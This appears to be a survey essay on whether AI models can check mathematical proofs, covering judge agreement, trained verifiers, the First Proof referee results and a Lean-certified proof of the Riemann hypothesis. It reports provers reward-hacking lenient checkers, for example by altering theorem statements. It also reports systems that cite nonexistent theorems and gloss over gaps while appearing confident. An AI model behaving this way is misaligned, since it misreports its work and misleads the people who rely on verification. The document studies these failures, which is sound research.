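The random baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the models that get a question wrong, and the other two attract 15% each. If two models err independently on that question, they will pick the same wrong option 53.5% of the time. Much of the agreement on HELM could therefore come from questions with tempting wrong options. Whatever the cause, a checker that solves a problem and compares answers will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake.

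Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were incorrect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy:

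similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If two real models with these accuracies agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

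Nine models then judged free-form answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because good models tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

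This similarity score depends on which answers models choose, not how they write, so the result suggests shared mistakes more than a preference for a familiar style. But models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, and Goel and colleagues note that they haven't established causation.

They also compared 130 models and found that the models' mistakes became more similar as accuracy increased. Their questions included mathematics, and the trend held within individual subjects as well as overall. Kim and colleagues also included mathematics, but their main figures are averages across all subjects. Neither study used proofs, and two models that choose the same wrong option won't necessarily overlook the same gap in an argument. Both studies also used models that are now old.

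### What a second look catches

Even if checkers share some of the prover's blind spots, another check can still catch flaws that the prover missed while writing. The pessimistic verification researchers had Gemini 3 Pro Preview solve the six problems of the 2025 IMO, then check its proofs in separate calls and revise them when it found a flaw. People marked the final proofs:

| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens used |
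|---|---|---|
| No separate checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| Up to twelve checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive checking | 22 | 985,000 |

With progressive checking, the score on one problem rose from 0 to 7, so the same model could improve its proofs a great deal without help from a different one. But two problems scored 0 with both checking methods, and six problems is a very small sample. The model also used about eight to ten times as many tokens when it checked its work, and using those tokens to write new proofs might have helped too.

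Asking the model to concentrate on one part of the proof at a time also seems to help. Checking a proof in short chunks found more errors than checking it as a whole, even though the model still went through the proof only once. But asking a model to find errors also produces false alarms. *Theorist Toolbox* treats each reported error as a lead to investigate, because the checker objected to differences in convention and demanded unnecessary generality.

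In Grayzel's 2026 results, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-120B caught some errors that DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed. DeepSeek, the most accurate of his three judges on the main collection, accepted 277 valid and 63 flawed proofs by itself. Requiring the other two models to accept each proof as well removed 18 of the flawed proofs (29%) but only 12 of the valid ones (4%).

If the judges had erred independently, acceptance by the other two would have raised the odds that a proof was valid by a factor of about 17. The actual factor was only 1.3, although borderline proofs may account for some of the difference.

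Adding more judges should improve a lenient checker much more than a strict one. Gemma, a lenient judge, accepted 183 flawed proofs and 325 valid ones on its own. Adding the other two judges removed 138 of the flawed proofs (75%), but also 60 of the valid ones (18%).

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) compares the costs of ways to reduce shared errors. Its measurements with a leading model use GSM8K and hard MATH problems rather than proofs. Using several verifiers greatly reduces the remaining errors but requires a call to each verifier for every answer. Having a perfect checker audit a random sample costs less and removes fewer errors. Such an audit isn't possible for informal proofs because nobody has a perfect checker for them.

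## Can training produce a reliable checker?

Most of the checkers discussed so far were general models that researchers simply asked to judge a proof. Companies train such models largely on problems with known final answers, where a program rewards the right answer regardless of the argument that led to it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, think this is why models so often accept proofs with obvious flaws. If they are right, models check proofs poorly because they lack practice, and more practice could improve them.

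### Training a checker on experts' scores

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. They collected 17,503 problems, mainly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed).

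The checker reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, its reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

as long as the response has the required format. Giving a fatally flawed proof a score of 1 therefore earns nothing, and giving it 0.5 earns half.

This reward depends only on the score, so a checker could receive the full reward for rejecting a flawed proof even if it invented the reason. Experts therefore also rated the checker's reports. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings by assessing whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

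On proofs set aside for validation, the average rating of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores it gave the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The second reward seems to have improved the checker's reasons but not its scores. The meta-verifier also supplied the ratings, so some of the rise could come from reports that it rates higher but that are no better.

### Rewarding a prover for admitting its mistakes

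Shao and colleagues then used the checker to train a prover. As in *QED*, a model that judged its own proof in the same response tended to accept it, even when the separate checker easily found flaws. So they had the prover add an assessment of its own proof, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (checker's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the prover's own score) × (rating of its self-assessment)

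The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the prover's score for itself and the checker's score. If the self-assessment gets the highest rating, the rewards are:

| Checker's score for the proof | Prover gives itself 1 | Prover gives itself 0.5 | Prover gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In each row, the prover gets the highest reward by agreeing with the checker. A prover that can't find a valid proof should therefore report that it failed, and one that finds a flaw should try to fix it before reporting it. But if the prover has found a fatal flaw that the checker missed, it gets 1.00 for claiming that the proof is correct and 0.76 for reporting the flaw, so the reward encourages honest reporting only of flaws the checker can find.

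### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As a prover improves, its errors become harder to find and experts need longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with this procedure:

1. The checker writes many independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier judges every report that claims a flaw several times. The report counts if most of these judgments confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reports give the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported flaw holds up, the label is 1. Otherwise they discard the proof or send it to an expert.

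In the last two rounds of training, all new labels came from this procedure. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

The procedure relies on the assumption that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is close to the view that refuting is easy. It is weakest when it labels a proof 1, meaning valid. If the checker misses a flaw in a proof every time, no report will mention it, so the proof gets that label and the next checker learns to accept it.

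### Results in competitions

The final model wrote 64 proofs for each contest problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then used the reports from these checks to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% (118 of 120 points) |

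The best human score in that Putnam was 90. Unnamed "mathematical experts" marked the proofs, and the paper doesn't say that official graders were involved. The problems were also public by then, so the model could have seen some solutions in training.

The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually found real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that a trained checker can guide a search for olympiad proofs. But Shao and colleagues don't report how often the checker accepts valid proofs or how often it accepts flawed ones, so we can't calculate how strongly an acceptance suggests that a proof is valid.

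*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system whose proofs were marked by official graders. The system used trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model, one of them trained with rewards much like DeepSeek's but without the part for self-assessment. Two trained versions each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it the highest score.

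At the 2026 IMO the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal cutoff. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own checkers had estimated the total at about 32, and so did a separate jury of models after the contest. The models scored the four solved problems accurately but gave Problems 3 and 6 about four points in total, while the official graders gave two. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot in model-based verification".

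### Rewarding correct reasons

The data behind AdvancedMathBench show more directly what training changes. Kong and colleagues made their checker by training Intern-S2 on proofs that experts had labelled, and measured the effect of each addition on the 94 proofs they had set aside. Each row up to the last includes the changes above it, and all results are for a single pass:

| Checker | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
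|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2 before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for correct reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| More valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Rewarding correct reasons raised the TNR by 4.8 points more than rewarding verdicts had, and hardly changed the TPR. At DeepSeek, a similar reward didn't make the scores more accurate. The results may differ because Kong and colleagues' reward model compared the checker's explanation with experts' notes, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier had to judge the explanation without such notes. However, 4.8 points is at most four or five proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, so the gain could also be due to chance.

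Changing the mix of training proofs had a larger effect. Most of the extra expert-labelled proofs were flawed, and training on them made the checker reject more proofs, both valid and flawed. Kong and colleagues then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs that stronger models had accepted raised the share of valid proofs the checker accepted (TPR) by 24.6 points and lowered the share of flawed proofs it rejected (TNR) by only 2.8.

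After this training, the checker's acceptance multiplied the odds that a proof is valid by about 3.5, compared with 1.6 before. If 30 of 100 proofs are valid, about 60% of the proofs the trained checker accepts are valid, up from 40% before training. Requiring eight passes to agree would raise this to about 69%.

Training can therefore improve weak checking, at least for this model, which overtook GPT-5.5 after training on a few thousand proofs. But the trained checker had an advantage in this comparison. Kong and colleagues claim only that it generalises to new proofs, and it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. It could also learn from its training which omissions these experts allow, an opportunity GPT-5.5 did not have.

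### Did the checker learn any mathematics?

A checker can score better by learning how strict graders are, without getting better at following an argument. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects. They trained Qwen3-30B on proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it for each correct verdict. They then tested it on 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions. They also used solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers, and half of these solutions reached the right answer.

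The second test works as a control. A solution with a wrong answer can't be valid, so a checker that follows the mathematics should accept almost none of these. The table shows precision (the share of accepted items that were correct) and recall (another name for the TPR):

| Instructions to the checker | Proof precision | Proof recall | Final-answer precision | Final-answer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
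| Ordinary, before training | 22.9% | 99.96% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary, after training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict, before training | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Strict, after training | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

When the checker was given ordinary instructions, training more than doubled its precision on proofs. But more than a third of the final-answer solutions it accepted still had wrong answers. The published figures imply that training raised the share of wrong-answer solutions it rejected from 56% to about 90%, but also raised the share of right-answer solutions it rejected from 33% to 83%. Training made the checker much stricter but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although some of the right-answer solutions it rejected probably did have flawed reasoning.

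An untrained checker given strict instructions also did about as well as a trained checker given ordinary ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the trained checker learned to notice faults of style or procedure, such as missing justifications, and to set a better threshold for accepting a proof, but they did not test this hypothesis directly. They also think that more training on harder proofs could improve the checker's mathematics.

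Kong and colleagues' results don't completely fit this explanation. Making a checker stricter raises the TNR and lowers the TPR, but their best checker improved on both. It must therefore have become better at distinguishing valid proofs from flawed ones, although the differences it learned to notice may not all be mathematical.

Some training data make it easy for a checker to learn features that predict the labels but don't make a proof correct. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem does not contain the word "triangle". This rule matched 65% of the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus test, more than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use hyphens to separate sections. *ProofVerifier* (2026) collects proofs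 from many sources, prompts and provers, which should make such shortcuts less useful.

### Labels from Lean

Another way to avoid noisy human labels is to get labels from a proof assistant instead. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof twice, once in prose and once in Lean. Lean checked the formal steps, and another model discarded proofs that had failed only because of the formal language. This produced 10,634 proofs with a label for every step. The checker trained on these labels takes only the prose as input.

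They compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small model. The first column shows the share of proofs in their own test for which the checker labelled every step correctly. The other two columns show balanced accuracy on whole solutions, for which guessing gets 50%:

| Checker | Own test | *Hard2Verify* | Olympiad solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 |
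| Trained on human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean's labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, for comparison | 78.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

Training the model to solve problems didn't help it check proofs, which supports the diagnosis that Shao and colleagues started from. Training it to check proofs did help, even though the labels came from a formal system it never saw. Part of the gain may just reflect better formatting, because responses that a program couldn't read counted as wrong. That scoring rule may also explain why the untrained model scored below 50% on *Hard2Verify*.

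The small checker nearly matched Claude on its own test but remained far behind on the other two. It may have learned conventions specific to Lean's labels, and some of those labels are wrong. Another Claude model reviewed 30 steps labeled with each of the two most common types of mathematical error and judged 13 in each group sound. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of these steps were correct, but their Lean versions had failed for formal reasons. A checker trained on such labels could learn to reject sound steps.

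### Why choosing a proof is easier than certifying one

A grader can also be useful without special training. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs of 145 competition problems with expert marks from 0 to 7, and used it to compare ways of prompting a grader. The best, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme and takes the median of five marks. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

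They then tested best-of-n selection on 29 other problems, with 16 proofs of each. The table shows the average expert mark of the selected proofs:

| Method of selection | Average mark out of 7 |
|---|---|
| o3 answering only "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Human experts' marks | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the yes-or-no judge and the experts. But only 14 of the 29 problems had a proof that scored at least 6 points. On the other 15, even a perfect selector would have picked an invalid proof, and that choice would have counted as a success if it was the best of the 16 proofs.

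A grader can be too generous and still choose well between proofs, because selection depends only on the order of the marks. Suppose experts give two proofs 6 and 3 points, and the grader gives them 7 and 6. The grader picks the better proof, but with a pass mark of 6 it would also accept the flawed one. Comparing proofs can also show the grader where to look for errors. If one proof relies on a lemma and another gives a counterexample to it, they can't both be right.

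Ma and colleagues think the yes-or-no judge did poorly because it can't rank proofs that get the same verdict. Mahdavi and colleagues later averaged 32 judgments per proof and found that marks out of 7 had no consistent advantage over yes-or-no verdicts. This may be because averaging 32 yes-or-no verdicts already gives a fairly fine scale.

ProofGrader used the same marking schemes as the experts. It did much worse at selecting proofs when it had no marking scheme or reference solution, and open problems have neither. Ma and colleagues found that it sometimes gave high marks to proofs whose central claims were false because they followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods.

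An experiment with GPT-5 shows how much harder it is to certify a proof. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, all written by a weaker model and all containing critical errors. It rejected 85% of them but accepted the other seven, so every proof it accepted was flawed. Giving it a reference solution or taking the majority of five judgments didn't solve the problem.

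### Training a prover against a checker

A checker becomes less reliable when developers use it to train a prover, because training rewards any proof the checker accepts, including flawed ones. Suppose that training makes accepted proofs more common and eliminates rejected ones, but otherwise leaves the mix unchanged:

| In every 100 proofs | Easier problems, before | Easier problems, after | Hard problems, before | Hard problems, after |
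|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 30 | 75 | 1 | 9 |
| Flawed, and the checker notices | 60 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the checker doesn't notice | 10 | 25 | 10 | 91 |
| Accepted by the checker | 40 | 100 | 11 | 100 |

In both cases, the prover writes more valid proofs after training, but the unchanged checker goes from rejecting most flawed proofs to rejecting none. On the hard problems, it accepts every proof, although 91% are flawed. Measuring the checker's true negative rate (the share of flawed proofs it rejects) on a benchmark before training would not have revealed this.

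In real training, the prover may learn a trick for getting wrong solutions accepted on hard problems and use it on problems it could have solved properly. The average reward can then rise while the share of correct solutions falls, which researchers call reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that this happened in a language model and that a correction during training reversed it.

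Researchers can measure reward hacking most directly on tasks with an exact checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker also scored every output. Training against one checker that was too lenient lowered the true reward in every repetition, and the drop was statistically significant in most. The task was synthetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to proofs.

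There is less evidence about informal proofs, which have no exact checker. *QED* reports that provers sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. The paper calls this a form of reward hacking. The proof of the changed statement may be valid, in which case a checker that doesn't compare that statement closely with the original will accept the proof.

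The developers of QED-Nano, a small prover, looked for reward hacking and found no clear sign of it. The prover first learned from proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then trained with rewards based on marking schemes (*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, 2026). A human evaluator agreed with the Gemini 3 Pro grader on most of the problems they examined, although the grader sometimes gave slightly higher scores (*QED-Nano*, 2026). Their scores differed substantially on one problem, for which other models had often tried similar approaches. The developers examined only some of the proofs, so they could have missed a rare exploit.

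### Attempts to prevent reward hacking

Developers can add a check for a particular exploit once they know about it. *Gaia2* (2026), which concerns AI agents rather than mathematics, describes an agent that learned to confuse a model judge by putting increasingly complex code into its outputs. Adding a style check stopped this, but an invalid proof that looks exactly like a valid one would pass such a check.

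A more general approach is to keep updating the checker. DeepSeek alternated between training the checker and training the prover, so the checker learned from the prover's newest errors. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a grader's instructions evolve alongside the prover. One revision added an instruction to ignore unsupported claims and statements that merely resemble the reference solution, and a later revision brought the grader's scores closer to human grades.

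*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measured how much updating a learned checker helps, using programs instead of proofs. A search designed to exploit a fixed checker reached a true reward of 0.178. When the researchers corrected the checker against real outcomes in every round, the true reward rose to 0.297. With a checker that had no exploitable errors, it was 0.869, so the corrections recovered only a small part of the loss. The corrections also made the checker undervalue the kind of program the search produced.

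Moshkov and colleagues rewarded their prover using one checker and had GPT-5.5 separately grade its work during training. The prover's scores rose under both judges, so it was probably not just learning to exploit the checker that rewarded it. But a flaw that both judges miss would inflate both scores. Detecting such a flaw requires a correct verdict from another source, which for an informal proof means human experts.

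## What happens with research proofs: expert referees and proof assistants

First Proof, the challenge that Lauren Williams helped set up, collects expert verdicts on research mathematics. Its problems come from the work of mathematicians who have solved them but haven't published the solutions, so a model can't have read the proofs in training.

### The February round

In February 2026 the organisers published ten problems and gave everyone a week to work on them. They set no rules and graded nothing, but mathematicians could discuss the solutions on a message board. According to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

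The First Proof team also tried public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review.

OpenAI used an unreleased model and gave it more help. For some problems, its researchers picked the best of several attempts. They sometimes asked the model to expand part of a proof after hearing from experts, and they had it go back and forth with ChatGPT to verify its work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on expert feedback, at least six solutions, including the one to problem 2, had a high chance of being correct. Six days after sharing the proofs, OpenAI reduced the number to five because the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians had convinced it that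 its proof for problem 2 was incorrect.

One of the six proofs OpenAI was most confident about failed within a week, even though experts had given feedback on them. Six proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody formally graded the other five.

### Thirty referees

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, so nobody could help a model. They recruited 30 experts to grade the solutions, three for each problem. At least two of the three reported on each solution without knowing which system had written it.

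The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or to be rejected. The organisers suggested that a solution with a mathematical error needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however badly the system had written it.

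One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models and combine their work. ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
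|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the first two ratings count as a pass, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, and technical faults corrupted some of Momus's runs.

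The only problem that all four systems solved was whether a certain kind of geometric object is always contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. The answer is no, and each system gave a counterexample. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had spent two or three hours trying to prove part of the opposite claim. When they started looking for a counterexample, they found one immediately.

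These results apply only to systems that were public in May 2026. Scientific American noted that in February the companies' internal efforts had far outperformed their public models, so the labs could probably have done better even then. The organisers planned to test and grade a third batch in a similar way between August and October.

### How much the harnesses' own checks caught

ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness used mostly the same model as ChatGPT, so comparing them with ChatGPT gives some idea of what the additional work achieved. On the nine problems that ProofCouncil attempted, it passed six, while ChatGPT passed four at about a thirtieth of the cost. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT and cost about 41 times as much. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of checking, because the extra cost can come from writing more proofs as well as from checking them.

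The submissions provide some further evidence. The organisers required a document for every problem, so a system that had noticed a fatal gap could only say so in the text. The editors' summaries mention a clear admission of this kind for five of the 22 solutions that failed:

| System | Failed solutions | Openly incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 3 | 1 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 0 |
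| Momus | 9 | 3 |

If we count all the remaining submissions as accepted by the systems, they accepted 34 solutions, of which 17 passed. Acceptance raised the odds that a solution was valid from 17:22 to 1:1, a factor of about 1.3, which is no better than for the most lenient graders of university proofs. The true factor could be higher if the summaries leave out some admissions, but it could also be lower. Technical faults in Momus sometimes inserted disclaimers into its output, so its admissions may not all come from successful checking. OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have discouraged admissions.

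The harnesses also tried to check citations. This may have helped, since the referees found wrong or unsupported citations in two of ProofCouncil's nine solutions and in at least seven of ChatGPT's ten. But ProofCouncil often failed to cite work it should have credited. For a problem about Möbius bands, it adapted a paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and reused his terminology and labels without citing him. A program that only checks whether each citation supports its claim can't detect missing citations.

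### Detail in the wrong places

Abouzaid and colleagues write that referees repeatedly found that the systems tended to work through the routine parts of an argument meticulously but gloss over the hardest steps. The systems would write that a key claim follows from "standard arguments", or cite papers that don't contain it.

ChatGPT's solution to a problem about matroids, which generalise linear independence, was mostly clear. It covered easy material at length, but dealt with the most crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important works unrelated to the claim.

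In another case ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, then deduced the result from it in a few trivial steps. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. A checker that accepts citations without looking them up would have found no error in the proof.

ChatGPT's solution to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation had a subtler version of this fault. ChatGPT correctly identified the property its proof needed at every point, but cited a result that guarantees it only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. The editors wrote that this hides the central difficulty and that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

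This pattern misleads checkers that rely on general impressions, because the careful passages make the whole solution look careful. The written detail is also less useful, because the longest gap is often at the step where the reader most needs help.

### Refuting was sometimes easy for the referees

The referees could reject some solutions quickly. One of Momus's solutions, about four-dimensional rectangles, began with two false inequalities. Enlarging both rectangles by a factor c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities can't hold at every size. Another proof, from the UCLA harness, relied on a false lemma, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample.

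ProofCouncil's solution to the matroid problem was much harder to judge. It relied on a "fact" supposedly in the literature, but one of its references proves only a special case and another is irrelevant. Much as the second view predicts, checking the solution then turned into research. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time on how one might prove it. They came up with some ideas but agreed that a proof would take substantial work, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

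The referees didn't have to finish that research, because a submission fails if it leaves out a proof it needs. In a probability problem, ChatGPT used a lemma that would, even in a slightly weaker form, imply an open conjecture. The referees could reject the solution without settling the conjecture once they found that the cited sources didn't contain the lemma. To certify the solution, they would have needed a proof of the lemma.

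Some correct solutions were also slow to read. All three referees agreed that the UCLA harness had solved a problem about lattices, but one found the technical arguments "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because they were so interleaved and unmotivated.

Even so, experts checked these proofs much faster than people had found the originals. The contributors of the lattice problem had spent four or five months on it and on a larger conjecture. Referees assessed the solutions to all ten problems at a two-day meeting, as part of five days of grading. That supports the view that checking is easier, but the reports compare the submissions with the contributors' own solutions, so knowing an argument that worked probably helped the referees.

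### Checking the Riemann hypothesis by machine

Levent Alpöge avoided human referees altogether when he released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how the primes are distributed. It states that for every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

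Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. A day after the release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, publicly documented his own checks.

One task was to confirm that the files work on other people's computers. All 175,187 of them compile without errors. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection. The result was identical to the exported proof, which is more than 61.5 billion bytes long.

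A proof that compiles could still be wrong, because Lean itself could have a bug. It has had bugs before, as Hindustan Times points out, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug. The communities therefore ran the proof through several independent checkers as well as the official kernel. Two of the independent checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to the joint statement quoted by Mint. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

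HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that five files exceeded a computation limit in another checker, lean4lean, but passed once Sutherland raised the limit. The official kernel had already accepted every file separately, but two further runs of it were still going on 22 November.

Using several checkers helps more with kernels than it did with language models, which tend to accept the same convincing but flawed proofs. A kernel applies fixed rules, so how convincing a proof sounds doesn't affect the result. Two kernels could still share a bug if their programmers misunderstood a rule in the same way. The formal proofs about con-leche and con-ron guard against this.

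It is unclear how long the checkers took, because the reported times are probably wrong. HeadTopics gives about 28 minutes for nanoda, a checker written in Rust, and 3 minutes and 15 seconds for con-leche. But con-leche needs 17 minutes for Mathlib alone on Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares such programs. To get through the exported Riemann proof in the reported time, it would have to process more than 300 million bytes a second. The original figures may have been in hours and minutes, not minutes and seconds. Either way, checking the proof took far less time than the six weeks Alpöge and Claude had spent finding it.

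The verifiers also had to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author declare any statement an axiom, so an author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then prove it in a single line. The kernel would accept this proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Sutherland confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Does the code state the hypothesis?

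A kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author claims. Suppose someone writes the Riemann hypothesis in Lean but restricts it to zeros with real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement is vacuously true and easy to prove. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

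Alpöge proved a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that other people had already written, so neither he nor Claude could have adapted it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added this statement and the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the verifiers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that the statement Alpöge proved is identical to Mathlib's.

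Lean Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, describes how a tool of this kind works. The user supplies one file with the target statement and a placeholder for the proof, and a second file that should contain the proof. The tool rechecks both with the kernel and confirms that the second file's theorems use only the standard axioms. Rechecking also protects against a file that tampers with Lean's record of what it has already proved.

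These tools only show that two formal statements match. People still have to judge whether Mathlib's definition expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities also made this judgment, and certified the statement as well as the proof. Sutherland also checked whether the proof could be used to derive statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to expose a faulty definition.

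Formal checking therefore still requires human judgement, but it leaves people much less to read. Instead of 17 million lines, they have to understand one short statement and the definitions it uses. They also have to read that statement carefully to see which cases it covers. For example, the files prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every L-function that mathematicians study.

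### A 900-page draft of the same theorem

A second claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still in ordinary prose. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft of about 900 pages without AI assistance and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, made the draft public within hours of the announcement. On 24 November, Understanding AI reported that mathematicians were still working through the draft.

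A machine certified 17 million lines in about a day, while experts with months of access had not determined whether 900 pages were correct. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Masullo hadn't finished writing and his readers had other work to do, but a program couldn't have checked even a finished draft.

Alpöge's result also doesn't help much with judging Masullo's draft, because a true theorem can have a flawed proof. The result only means nobody can refute the draft by finding a zero in the wrong place.

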